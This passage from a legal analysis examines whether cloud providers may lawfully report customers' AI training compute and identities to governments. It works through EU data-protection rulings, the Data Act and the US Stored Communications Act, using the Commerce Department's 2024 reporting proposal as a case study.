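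The Court of Justice accepted a duty of this kind in a 2023 case about EU rules that require carmakers to give independent repairers and parts dealers access to repair information, including vehicle identification numbers. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU on Vehicle Identification Numbers* (2023), the court found that the duty served competition in the repair market and that searching by number was the most effective way to identify a vehicle. An EU law requiring cloud providers to name a contact at each very large customer could likewise satisfy Article 6(3) if the ministry needed the name to reach the customer.

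A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission put the declarations online. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) accepted the aim of preventing corruption but ruled against publishing the names of spouses, partners and close relatives. The ruling did not address the filing of the declarations. A public register of the people behind large training runs would likewise be harder to defend than a confidential report to a ministry.

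Some national laws would not bind the provider. Italy required online platforms and search engines to join a national register and regularly send an authority a document on their economic situation. As PwC's *ECJ* reports, the Court of Justice held that a member state cannot impose additional obligations on an online provider established in another member state. This rule comes from the EU's e-Commerce Directive, which has narrow exceptions and appears to cover cloud rental. An Italian law requiring every cloud provider to report its large customers would therefore probably not bind AWS's Luxembourg company, or give it a legal ground for reporting them under Article 6(1)(c). But Luxembourg or the EU could pass such a law.

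The public-interest ground, Article 6(1)(e), also needs a basis in EU or national law. Public authorities use it most. A provider might rely on it if a law allowed but did not require cloud companies to help a regulator with a defined task.

### The Latvian car advertisements

The closest precedent for a usage feed is Case C-175/20, which concerned used-car advertisements. On 28 August 2018, the Latvian tax authority wrote to SS, a company that ran an advertising portal. According to Horten's *EU judgment tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls*, the letter told SS to restore the authority's access to the identification numbers of vehicles on the portal. SS also had to provide details of every passenger-car advertisement placed between 14 July and 31 August, including the text, the price and the seller's telephone number, in a format the authority could filter. The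 deadline was 3 September. If SS could not restore access, it had to send the previous month's advertisements by the third day of every month, with no end date.

The authority, which was not investigating any particular seller, wanted the data so it could work out which sellers might be breaking tax law (Mikiver and Siitam, 2024, *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR*). A ministry that collected usage figures to look for unreported training runs would be doing much the same.

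SS objected that the request was disproportionate. The authority's management and an administrative court rejected the objection, and the appeal court then referred questions to the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2022 that the GDPR applied to the request. Lexxion's *‘SS’ SIA v Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* explains that the EU directive on police data did not apply because the tax authority was not acting as a law-enforcement body. The authority therefore had to follow the GDPR's principles, including data minimisation, which limits data to what the purpose requires. Under Article 23, a law can restrict those principles only if it does so clearly and precisely.

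The court allowed recurring bulk requests if the data are necessary for specific purposes and the collection covers a period no longer than strictly necessary, according to Wahl's *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests* (2022). The authority must prove that both conditions are met. According to Eubelius' *Information requested by the tax authorities?* (2022), the request must state its specific purpose unless the statute spells out which data companies must send. The court left it to the Latvian judges to decide whether this request met the conditions.

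The Latvian statute was very general. It required advertising services to give the tax authority, on request, any information they had on taxpayers who used them. Mikiver and Siitam found the judgment unclear on whether the statute was detailed enough, but they interpret it to mean that a general law is enough if the request gives fuller reasons. They would still want a detailed law before an authority mined the data to single people out, a step the court did not have to consider.

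Suppose a ministry used a similarly general law to order every cloud provider to send its launch logs each month, so that the ministry could find training runs above 10^25 operations. It would need chip types and chip-hours, but not logins, the time of day when someone launched a machine, or any data on the freelance developer who used 11,520 chip-hours. After C-175/20, the ministry would have to justify each field, each group of customers and the length of the programme. A twice-yearly list of customers above the threshold, with one business contact for each, would be much easier to justify.

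The provider must also check the request. Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 54* reports that Advocate General Bobek, who advised the court, treated the case as a disclosure between two controllers, each with its own duties. Eubelius warns that a company could be liable for answering an unlawful request. A provider that received the order for monthly logs should therefore ask why the ministry needs the logins before sending any.

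### Voluntary reports

If no law requires a report, the provider's best remaining ground is legitimate interests, in Article 6(1)(f). The provider has to show that it or someone else has a legitimate interest, that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and that the interests or rights of the people concerned do not override that interest. Under the EDPB's guidelines, as quoted in National Law Review's *EDPB Adopts Opinion Processors and Guidelines Legitimate Interests*, a provider should not treat this ground as a "last resort" or choose it merely because it seems less demanding than the others.

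The case for voluntary reports is reasonable. A provider has an interest in stopping people from misusing its machines, and the public has an interest in knowing who is training very powerful models. The personal details are usually limited to a name, a work email address and perhaps a time of launch. Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, a controller also has a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to the authorities. A provider that saw signs of an attack on a power grid could rely on this recital to give them the account holder's name.

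However, the recital refers to individual cases, or several cases connected with the same crime or threat, while a quarterly report would cover customers whom nobody suspects of anything. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that a private company cannot rely on legitimate interests to collect and store data preventively for law enforcement if this is unrelated to its business. A cloud provider can answer that it already collects names and usage for billing, but it could not say the same about directors' home addresses if it had gathered them only for the ministry.

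Necessity is the hardest condition to meet, because a ministry can learn how much compute a company used without receiving anyone's name, and can ask the company if it wants a contact. The ministry also needs its own legal ground to receive the names, and Article 6 bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks.

People can also object to reports based on legitimate interests, for reasons relating to their own situation. For example, if an engineer who objects has fled a country whose government might obtain the report, the provider would have to remove the engineer's name unless it could show compelling grounds for keeping it. This right does not apply to reports that the law requires.

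A provider could probably rely on legitimate interests to name one business contact at each very large customer, if it told those people in advance. Legitimate interests would be a weak ground for regularly reporting launch logs.

### A new purpose for old records

A provider that has a ground for a report may still be unable to use records it collected for something else. Under the GDPR's **purpose limitation** principle, it may not use personal data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Consent removes the problem, and so does an EU or national law that is necessary and proportionate to protect national security, public security or another objective listed in Article 23. Otherwise the provider has to weigh at least the five factors in Article 6(4). For a launch log that it collected to secure and bill the service, they point in different directions:

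- **Link between the purposes:** Billing and reporting both measure usage, but neither calculation needs the engineer's name.
- **Context:** The engineer uses the service for an employer and probably doesn't expect the provider to inform a ministry.
- **Nature of the data:** A work login and a launch time are not sensitive in the way health data are.
- **Consequences:** Most engineers would notice nothing, but one could face an investigation.
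- **Safeguards:** The provider could replace names with codes or limit who sees the log.

A contact name on a threshold notice might well pass this test. A log that let officials follow individual engineers probably would not.

A provider could avoid the test for future records by listing government reports among its purposes when it collects the data. It would still need a legal ground and would still have to apply the test to records it logged before the change.

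The provider must also tell people about the reports. When it collects details directly from an engineer, it must name the ministry, and it must describe any new purpose before using the data for it. If the employer supplied the details, the provider generally has up to a month to give notice, but must do so no later than the first disclosure to the ministry. It doesn't have to give notice about details from the employer if a law expressly requires the disclosure and protects people's interests. The GDPR has no such exception for details collected from the engineer, so the provider must give notice even of a compulsory report, unless the engineer already knows or a law restricts the duty.

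Public authorities that receive data in a particular inquiry do not count as "recipients" under the GDPR, so a privacy notice need not name a prosecutor who once asked for an invoice. A ministry that receives reports every six months is not conducting a particular inquiry, so the provider should list it in the notice. If an engineer asks who received their data, a 2023 ruling against the Austrian postal service normally requires the provider to name the specific ministry.

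An unpublished agreement between the provider and the ministry does not satisfy the duty to tell people that their data will be shared. In *Bara* (2015), Romania's tax agency had sent self-employed people's income data to the health insurance fund under a protocol between the two bodies, and the fund then demanded unpaid contributions. The Court of Justice, applying the GDPR's predecessor, held that the state should have informed the people concerned.

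### Records handled for the customer

A provider has less freedom when it handles records as the customer's processor. Article 28(3)(a) lets it depart from the customer's instructions only if EU or member-state law requires it to. It must then tell the customer about the legal requirement before sending anything, unless that law forbids telling the customer on important grounds of public interest.

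Suppose the company in the example keeps its launch logs in a storage bucket, and a ministry invites the provider to join a voluntary programme. The provider may not copy the logs into its report, because no law requires it to and the company has not instructed it to. An order under a US statute would not meet the exception either, even if the contract allowed the disclosure.

### The rulings on communications data

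Some reporting plans would require providers to keep records longer as well as send them. The Court of Justice of the European Union has restricted such duties for telephone and internet companies. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it annulled an EU directive under which those companies stored data on everyone's communications for six months to two years. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it ruled that national laws generally may not require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data, which show whom people contact and where they go. On the same day, it ruled in *Privacy International* that the UK could not require companies to send such data in bulk to its security agencies.

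The court allows several exceptions. A state facing a serious threat to national security may order general retention for a limited time, subject to review by a court or independent body. It may require retention for a particular group or place, chosen on objective grounds. It may also require companies to keep records of the civil identity of all their users.

Most cloud usage records differ greatly from traffic data, since a count of chip-hours doesn't show who called whom. Renting out a chip is also not normally a communications service under EU telecoms law. But *La Quadrature du Net* also dealt with a French rule for hosting companies. The court held that the GDPR, read with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, does not allow a law requiring these companies to keep, generally and indiscriminately, personal data about their services. The EU's Digital Services Act gives cloud computing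 as an example of hosting, so this part of the ruling probably covers AWS, Google and Microsoft when they rent out machines.

A law that made every cloud provider keep all users' logins and IP addresses for years would therefore be vulnerable to legal challenge. A law that covered only customers who use more than 10^25 operations would be much more likely to survive one, because the threshold is an objective way to choose them. A duty to keep each customer's verified name would also have a good chance of surviving, by analogy with the exception for civil identity. These rulings would still allow a law requiring providers to keep records of a corporation's chip-hours, which contain no information about anyone's private life.

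In C-175/20, the court cited its communications rulings even though the case concerned tax administration. Mikiver and Siitam think those rulings shaped its reasoning, but point out that criminal proceedings are usually more intrusive than administrative ones. The court's willingness to consider collection with no end date suggests it may be less strict with regulators than with the police.

### Demands from outside the EU

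Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's or authority's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) apply this rule to any official request, whatever the authority calls it and whether or not it can punish a refusal. They cover requests from tax authorities and banking regulators as well as the police, so they would also cover one from the US export-control agency.

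A company in the EU may still answer a foreign request without such an agreement if it passes a two-step test. It needs a legal ground under Article 6 and a separate ground for sending the data abroad, and the request itself does not count as either.

The European Data Protection Board says that consent will usually be an inappropriate ground under Article 6 where an authority is exercising its powers, and that performance of a contract is unavailable as a ground. It accepts legitimate interests only in exceptional circumstances. In one situation involving foreign law enforcement, it concluded that people's rights would override a company's interest in avoiding penalties for refusing to comply. If a treaty provides for cooperation between governments, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to its domestic counterpart.

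The GDPR offers three main routes for sending data abroad. The European Commission can decide that a country's protection is adequate. Without such a decision, the sender can rely on safeguards such as a binding agreement between public bodies, which has to give people enforceable rights and independent redress. Article 49 also has exceptions, including one for transfers that serve important public interests recognised in EU or national law. The EDPB reads the exceptions narrowly and says they mainly concern occasional transfers, so they are a poor basis for a report every six months.

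International agreements that let a foreign authority approach a company directly are rare. The EDPB's example, a protocol to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, was not in force when the EDPB adopted the guidelines in June 2025. The protocol concerns criminal investigations, so it would not help an agency that wanted regular figures on lawful training runs.

### Chip-hours and the Data Act

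Article 48 does not protect a company's total chip-hours, because they are not personal data. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, partly fills this gap by covering non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Its wording is wide enough to include the provider's own usage measurements as well as customer content.

Under Article 32, a foreign order for such data is enforceable only under an international agreement. Providers must also take adequate steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining the data where this would conflict with EU or national law. If there is no agreement and compliance would risk such a conflict, the provider may comply only when the foreign legal system meets these conditions:

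- The order must give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for example by linking the data to particular suspects or infringements.
- A court must be able to review the provider's objection.
- That court must have the power to take account of interests that EU or national law protects.

The provider can ask a national authority for an opinion, especially if the data might include trade secrets. If it complies, it must send only the minimum data the request allows. It must first tell the customer about a request for "its data", but can delay doing so if notice would hinder law enforcement. It is uncertain whether chip-hours measured by the provider count as the customer's data.

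A standing duty to report every large customer would probably not meet the condition on specific orders, but that matters only if the report would conflict with EU or national law. The most likely source of conflict is trade-secrets law, which protects information that is secret and commercially valuable because it is secret, if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. A company could argue that a figure of 11.8 million chip-hours reveals the scale of an unannounced model. AWS's standard terms include no promise to keep usage confidential. A company whose provider had signed such a promise would have a much stronger argument, because disclosing a trade secret in breach of it is generally unlawful.

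### From Luxembourg to Washington

Suppose the company rented its 8,192 chips in an EU data centre under the standard contract with AWS's Luxembourg company. The US export-control agency writes to the Luxembourg company asking for the total chip-hours, the administrator's name and email address, and the log showing who launched the 1,024 instances. It also wants an update every six months.

The Luxembourg company could probably send the chip-hours, because the GDPR does not cover them and it is hard to find another EU or Luxembourg law that would forbid the disclosure under the standard terms. But it would not have to send them, because the agency could not enforce its demand in Luxembourg without an international agreement. If the customer had negotiated a confidentiality clause, the company should refuse, or at least ask for the national authority's opinion on trade secrets.

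The Luxembourg company should normally refuse to send the administrator's details. No EU or Luxembourg law in this example requires the disclosure, and wanting good relations with a US regulator is hardly an exceptional circumstance. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the Commission's 2023 adequacy decision, would not help because it covers US organisations that certify compliance with its principles, and a federal agency cannot join. The company could instead give the agency's address to the customer, whose administrator could then decide whether to reply.

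The case for refusal is clearest for the launch log, because it contains more personal data than the agency needs to calculate compute and because updates every six months would not be occasional transfers.

The agency could instead order AWS's US parent to produce the records. The EDPB says Article 48 does not apply if the parent asks its European subsidiary for them, but the subsidiary must still pass both steps of the test. If the parent has certified under the Data Privacy Framework, the adequacy decision, while in force, may cover the transfer. The subsidiary would still need an Article 6 ground for sending the engineer's name, and a US order to the parent is not a legal obligation under EU law.

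If the parent already holds the records because it runs billing or metering for the whole group, the agency needs nothing from Luxembourg. The GDPR may still apply to the parent's copy, since it covers processing connected with the activities of an EU establishment wherever it takes place. The parent could therefore face a US order to disclose the log and a European duty not to. It could reduce the conflict by keeping engineers' names in the EU and sending only company totals to its US billing system.

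### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since made some voluntary reports easier. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a ground called "recognised legitimate interests", which requires no balancing test. It covers disclosures to a body that asks for personal data and states that it needs the data for a public task with a basis in law. It also covers disclosures necessary to protect national security or prevent crime. A UK ministry with a suitable statutory task could therefore ask a willing provider for an administrator's name, and the provider would not have to weigh the administrator's interests against the ministry's. The provider would still have to show that the disclosure was necessary and tell people about it. The UK version of the GDPR has no Article 48, and the EU's Data Act is not part of UK law, but a provider in London that sent personal data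 to a US agency would still have to satisfy the UK's rules on transfers.

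## The US Stored Communications Act and reports to federal agencies

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what cloud providers may tell American government agencies about any customer, including a corporation. It therefore protects records of a company's chip-hours, which the GDPR does not.

### What the ban covers

The Act is chapter 121 of the federal criminal code, titled *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*. It applies to electronic communication services, such as email, and to remote computing services. Section 2711, *Definitions for chapter*, defines a **remote computing service** as one that provides the public with "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. Renting out AI chips over the internet fits that description well.

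Section 2702(a)(3) forbids the provider of such a service to "knowingly divulge a record or other information pertaining to" a customer to any governmental entity. The ban covers **non-content records**, meaning information about a customer other than the contents of communications. A governmental entity is a department or agency of the United States, a state or a local government. The ban therefore applies to disclosures to the FBI and to a state electricity regulator that wants to know how much power each AI company uses.

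A separate ban covers disclosure of contents to any recipient. It protects material that a customer sends to the service electronically and material that the service's computers create by processing it, which includes both the training data and the finished weights. But the provider must hold the material solely to store or process it for the customer, so a contract that let the provider use the data for other services could weaken the protection.

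The AWS contract does not promise to keep a company's chip-hours from a government, but the Stored Communications Act forbids AWS from disclosing those records to an American government.

A customer can sue a provider that knowingly breaks the ban and recover at least $1,000 in damages. If federal officials wilfully violate the Act, the injured party can recover at least $10,000 from the United States, but must first present a claim to the agency within two years.

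### The seven exceptions

Section 2702(c), as printed in the U.S. Code (2018), lets a provider disclose non-content records:

- when section 2703, on subpoenas, court orders and warrants, authorizes it
- with the "lawful consent" of the customer or subscriber
- when disclosure is necessarily incident to providing the service or protecting the provider's own rights or property
- to a governmental entity, if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay
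- to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, in connection with a report of child sexual abuse material
- to anyone other than a governmental entity
- to a foreign government whose order falls under a special agreement with the United States

The emergency exception would probably cover a report of an attack on a power grid that supplied hospitals, but not a quarterly list of large training runs, even if officials thought the resulting models might become dangerous in a year or two.

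The exception for protecting the provider's rights and property lets a cloud company report a customer who paid with a stolen card or broke into another customer's machines. Avoiding a fine for withholding a report should not count as protecting property, though a provider might argue that it does, because any agency could then get around the Act's ban on disclosure by threatening a fine.

The exception for child sexual abuse material is the most useful guide to what Congress intended. Federal law requires online services to report this material when they learn of it, and the Act has a matching exception that lets them disclose the related customer records. Congress wrote this permission into the Act when it wanted providers to report without a subpoena, but it has written none for reports on AI training or computing use.

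A private auditor is not a governmental entity, so a provider could disclose its customers' usage figures to one under the sixth exception. Avellar and Grunewald's plan, under which accredited auditors might receive the figures, could rely on this exception if the auditors kept the figures. If an auditor merely forwarded every file to the Commerce Department, a court might well treat the provider as having disclosed the records to the department.

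Foreign ministries also fall outside the definition of a governmental entity. On the wording alone, a US provider could report a customer's chip-hours to a French ministry without legal process, but not to a US federal agency. That reading is less certain because Congress added the seventh exception in 2018, which would hardly have been necessary if the sixth already allowed disclosure to every foreign government.

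### What each kind of legal process can reach

Section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets out what an agency must have to compel a provider to hand over records.

A subpoena is the easiest to obtain, because many agencies can issue one without asking a judge. A federal or state statute must authorize the subpoena, unless it is for a grand jury or trial. A subpoena covers a fixed list of records: the customer's name and address, session times and durations, length and types of service, subscriber numbers and temporarily assigned network addresses, and the means and source of payment.

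An agency needs a court order to obtain other non-content records. To get one, it must give a judge "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. The provider can ask the judge to cancel or narrow the order if the request is unusually large or would be an undue burden. A search warrant, which requires probable cause, can cover both records and contents.

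| Record from the 60-day rental | Least demanding process that reaches it |
|---|---|
| Company's name, billing address and payment card | Subpoena |
| Type of machine and dates of service | Subpoena |
| Administrator's login times and IP address | Subpoena, at least for ordinary logins |
| Total chip-hours and the amount of the invoice | Probably a court order |
| Log of the command that launched 1,024 instances | Probably a court order |
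| Chip utilization, power draw and faults on the company's machines | Court order |
| Training data and checkpoints | Warrant, in practice |
| Number of chips in the data centre | None under this Act, because the record is about the provider |

The statute also lets an agency obtain contents with a subpoena or court order if it first notifies the customer. The table lists a warrant because of Fourth Amendment rulings, which the next section covers.

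The government needs a court order to get chip utilization data from a provider, because nothing on the list of records available by subpoena resembles it. A regulator that wants to count training runs above 10^25 operations is not conducting a criminal investigation, so it cannot get the order, and without probable cause of a crime it cannot get a warrant either. It would have to ask the customer for the data, get the customer's consent for the provider to disclose it, or use a default utilization rate.

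The 11.8 million chip-hours are harder to classify. The list covers the company's means of payment and the type of machine it used, but not the amount it paid or the number of machines. An agency could argue that each machine's run, from launch to shutdown, is a "session". A subpoena for session times would then produce 1,024 entries of 60 days each, and multiplying by 24 hours a day and eight chips per machine would give the total. The provider could answer that a session means a period when somebody is connected to the service, not two months of unattended computation. The provider has the better argument, since the rest of the list describes who the customer is, how they pay and when they are connected, but the agency's reading is not absurd. The outcome determines whether a subpoena can establish the 4.2 × 10^25 ceiling.

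An agency that obtains non-content records under this section does not have to tell the customer. The customer will hear about it only if the provider has promised to give notice and no order forbids it.

The Act can also stop records from expiring. If a governmental entity requests it, a provider must preserve its existing records for 90 days while the agency seeks legal process, and for another 90 days if the agency renews the request. If an agency asked AWS on the last day of the 60-day run to preserve the event history, AWS would have to keep the entry for the launch for at least another 90 days. A request ten months later would come too late, because the duty covers only records the provider still has.

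Under section 2713, which Congress added in 2018, a provider must meet its obligations under the Act for any data in its possession, custody or control, even if it stores the data in another country. The 2018 law also lets a provider ask a court to cancel a demand for contents that conflicts with certain foreign countries' laws. That procedure doesn't cover other records, so a US company ordered to produce a European engineer's launch log would have to rely on the courts' general rules about conflicts with foreign law.

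### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting duty that would bypass this system of subpoenas and orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) set out rules for US companies that rent out computing infrastructure and for their US resellers. The proposal was meant to implement two executive orders, from January 2021 on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services and from October 2023 on AI. Both relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets the president regulate transactions with foreigners during a declared national emergency.

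Each provider would have had to run a customer identification programme. The provider would ask every new customer for enough information to tell whether the customer and its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner was anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25% of it. The provider would verify the identity of foreign customers and collect their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP address and time of each access to the account. It would keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

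Under the second duty, a provider that knew a foreign customer was training, or could be training, a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks would have had 15 days to report it. Awareness of a high probability would have counted as knowledge. The report would have included the customer's identifying details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's practices for protecting the model's weights. The bureau could then have asked for more information, and the provider would have had another 15 days to answer.

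A provider could have earned an exemption from the identification rules by running an approved programme to deter abuse of its services. The exemption did not cover the training reports.

If the company in the running example were foreign and its model met the technical conditions, the provider could have faced a civil penalty for not reporting. The maximum was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the rental costs about $23.6 million, so the maximum would be about $47 million. An individual who committed a wilful violation could have faced up to 20 years in prison.

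The comment period for the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The i2Coalition, an association of hosting and cloud companies, asked in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be able to rely on customers' certifications about their AI models. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF doubted that the identification rules would stop a group like Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers who had used valid accounts to hide in American networks.

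The proposal had not become law by March 2025, the date of the copy summarized in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. By then President Trump had revoked the October 2023 order that the training reports came from. The revocation did not remove the basis for the customer identification rules, which came from the 2021 order Trump had signed in his first term.

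### The argument that the reports were illegal

Six days before the comment period closed, two lawyers with long experience of government demands for data argued that the training reports conflicted with the Stored Communications Act. Richard Salgado had directed law enforcement and information security at Google for 13 years, and Robert Litt had been general counsel to the US Director of National Intelligence. The argument of Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, has three steps:

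1. The companies covered by the proposal provide remote computing services. The proposal defined their business as offering "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", which closely matches the Act's definition.
2. The Act bars those companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, consent or another exception. The proposal required them to do so.
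3. A regulation or executive order cannot override a statute. The emergency-powers statute behind the proposal is older and more general than the Act, so it does not override the Act either.

They added that Congress could have made an exception for national emergencies declared by the president but did not. The history of the emergency exception supports their argument. Congress created the exception for customer records in 2001 and rewrote it in 2006, dropping a requirement that the danger be "immediate", but both versions concerned death or serious physical injury.

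The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, reached the same conclusion in its comments to the department, but distinguished between keeping records and reporting them to the government. It found no conflict between the Act and the record-keeping rules, because a provider that verifies a customer's name and stores it for two years has not divulged anything to the government. An investigator who later needs the name can subpoena it. The group still objected to the record-keeping on privacy grounds, warning that providers would accumulate copies of passports and other documents that hackers would want to steal.

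Under this distinction, a government can still require providers to collect good records now and obtain the ones it needs case by case. But an agency then has to know whom to ask about, which it was meant to learn from the training reports.

The Center for Democracy & Technology also argued that the IP address records might require a court order rather than a subpoena. That is doubtful for an ordinary login, because the records available by subpoena include session times and temporarily assigned network addresses. The argument is stronger for the proposal's full demand, because it covered the date and time of every administrative action, not just session times.

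The group named national security letters, which the FBI issues without a judge's approval, as another lawful way to get subscriber details from a remote computing service. But section 2709, which authorizes these letters, refers to providers of wire or electronic communication services, so a company that only rents out processors could contest a letter it receives.

The proposal does not mention the Act. The closest it comes is a passage about European and Californian privacy law, where the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had tried to make the rules consistent with national and international obligations, and that the information would either be unprotected or fall under an exemption. The bureau did not identify an exemption for the training reports. Salgado and Litt allowed that the department might have an explanation. It could make at least three arguments: that some providers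 fall outside the Act, that customers consent, and that another statute authorizes the reports.

### Private clusters, bare metal and corporate customers

The Act covers only services offered "to the public". AWS, Google and Microsoft meet this condition, since anyone with a payment card can open an account. A company that runs a cluster for its own researchers does not offer a service to the public. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that a firm that gave its consultants access to its internal email system was not serving the public, because the consultants had access only through their work for the firm.

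A data centre built for one AI developer falls between these cases. If the owner sells computing to many customers and has reserved one building for this developer, the developer is still the customer of a public service. If the owner was formed to serve that developer and would turn away anyone else, the *Andersen* reasoning suggests that the Act doesn't apply. Some of the largest training runs could therefore fall outside the Act's protection.

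Bare-metal rental, in which the customer gets whole physical machines without the provider's virtualization software, is easier to classify. The Commerce proposal expressly included it. The provider still owns the processors and the customer still uses them over a network, so the missing software probably does not matter. In colocation, by contrast, the customer owns the chips and rents floor space, power and cooling. The landlord supplies no processing, so its record of the customer's electricity use would probably fall outside the Act.

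The ban protects a "subscriber" or "customer", and the wider communications-privacy law from which the Act borrows its definitions counts corporations as persons. Neither the ban nor the definition of a remote computing service mentions individuals. The ban therefore protects records of a company's chip-hours in the same way as a freelance developer's.

The customers in the Commerce proposal were foreign, but that does not exclude them from the Act's protection. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the same body of law protected an Indian citizen's emails on Microsoft's US servers, because the statute covers "any person," which the court read to include foreign citizens.

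The first step in Salgado and Litt's argument therefore holds for ordinary cloud rental but may fail for single-tenant data centres. The Center for Democracy & Technology made the same limited claim, writing that providers under the proposal would "usually" also be covered by the Act. It suggested, among other remedies, limiting the reporting duty to companies the Act does not cover. That would make the rule lawful but would exempt AWS, Google and Microsoft, the providers from which foreign customers are most likely to rent chips.

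### Consent in the contract

The second exception offers the simplest way to make regular reports lawful. It requires only "lawful consent" and does not specify when or how the customer must give it. Congress has been stricter elsewhere in the same chapter. Until 2013, a video rental company could share a customer's records only with "informed, written consent" given "at the time the disclosure is sought", according to the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*. Section 2702 has no such wording, which suggests that a cloud customer can consent in advance, in a contract.

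To count as customer consent, the clause would have to describe the disclosure. In 2013, a federal court in California let a wiretapping case over Gmail proceed because Google's terms had not made clear that it would scan users' email to build advertising profiles. By the same reasoning, AWS could not treat its privacy notice as consent to a voluntary reporting programme. The notice allows disclosure when "appropriate to comply with the law", but the law forbids this disclosure without the customer's consent. AWS's silence about chip-hours does not amount to consent either.

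A clause stating that "the provider will report your monthly chip-hours to the Department of Commerce" would probably be enough for consent. The consent must come from the customer, which is the company, so individual engineers don't need to sign. The company could also consent for one project and refuse for the next.

It is less clear whether consent would be valid if the department ordered every provider to include the clause. Companies accept many contract terms that regulators require, and a customer who disliked this one could buy its own chips. But if every cloud had to demand consent, the government could use the exception to defeat the rule, and a court might decide that such consent was not "lawful". The 2024 proposal did not go this far. It would have required providers to explain how they notify customers about the disclosure of identifying information. Notice alone is weaker evidence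 of consent than a signed term, but renting the chips after reading a clear notice might still count as consent.

If a company rents its 8,192 chips through a reseller, the provider's customer may be the reseller. The reseller could consent to disclosure of information about its own account, but it is unclear whether that consent would cover what the provider knows about the company using the chips.

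### Totals that name no customer

The ban covers information "pertaining to a subscriber to or customer of" the service. A statement that a provider sold 900 million chip-hours to 4,000 customers last quarter doesn't naturally pertain to any one customer. The number of chips in a building, or the building's power draw, fits that wording even less, because it describes the provider's equipment.

Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have certified each year how many customers they had and how many foreign accounts they had been unable to verify. Neither Salgado and Litt nor the Center for Democracy & Technology objected to these totals, though both were writing mainly about the training reports. Providers would also have had to include details of each unverified account in the certification, including the date they opened it and any other information on its nature. Providing those details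 would mean disclosing records about particular customers, even if the provider left out their names.

Removing a customer's name helps a provider less under the Act than under the GDPR. The GDPR's protection depends on whether anyone can identify the person, but the Act's ban has no such test. A row reading "Customer 17: 11.8 million chip-hours" still pertains to a customer. A provider could argue that an agency learns nothing about anyone from such a row, and a court might accept that if the agency could not tell who the customer was. But so few companies rent clusters of this size that an agency could often identify the customer.

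A regional total raises the same problem if only two customers rent large clusters in that region. The Act sets no minimum number of customers for a total, so a cautious provider would set its own minimum and combine regions that have fewer customers than that.

Totals would show a government how much computing power is available, how heavily customers use it and whether large clusters are moving abroad, but not which customer passed 10^25 operations.

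### Emergency powers, export controls and the Defense Production Act

Salgado and Litt's third step is the most open to challenge. They describe the emergency-powers statute as general, but it expressly lets the government require "any person" to keep records and furnish reports on the transactions it covers. The department could argue that renting chips to a foreigner is such a transaction and that Congress has therefore authorized the report.

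That argument is reasonable but would probably fail. When two statutes conflict, American courts try to give effect to both before deciding that one displaces the other. Here they could read the reporting power to cover every transaction except where another law protects the records. The department could still collect reports from chip exporters, banks and colocation landlords. The Stored Communications Act also lacks an exception that Congress had written into the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which restricts government access to bank records but expressly preserves reports required by federal statutes and the rules made under them.

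A provider with conflicting duties under the two laws might report anyway, because the fine for not reporting could run to tens of millions of dollars, while the minimum damages for disclosure are $1,000. The Act also gives a complete defence to a provider that relied in good faith on a "statutory authorization", and the provider would argue that the rule was one. A customer worried about its privacy might do better to challenge the rule in court before any reports were due.

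Export-control law is a newer source of authority. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018, so the Stored Communications Act does not take priority over it as the later statute. But the Stored Communications Act deals more specifically with cloud customers' records, and Congress revised its exceptions in March 2018 without adding one for export controls.

According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the department's powers under the 2018 law include keeping a list of controlled items, requiring licences to export them and investigating violations. It is uncertain whether these powers cover renting out chips that never leave the data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the bureau had also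 supported a bill to expand its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought the bill was necessary.

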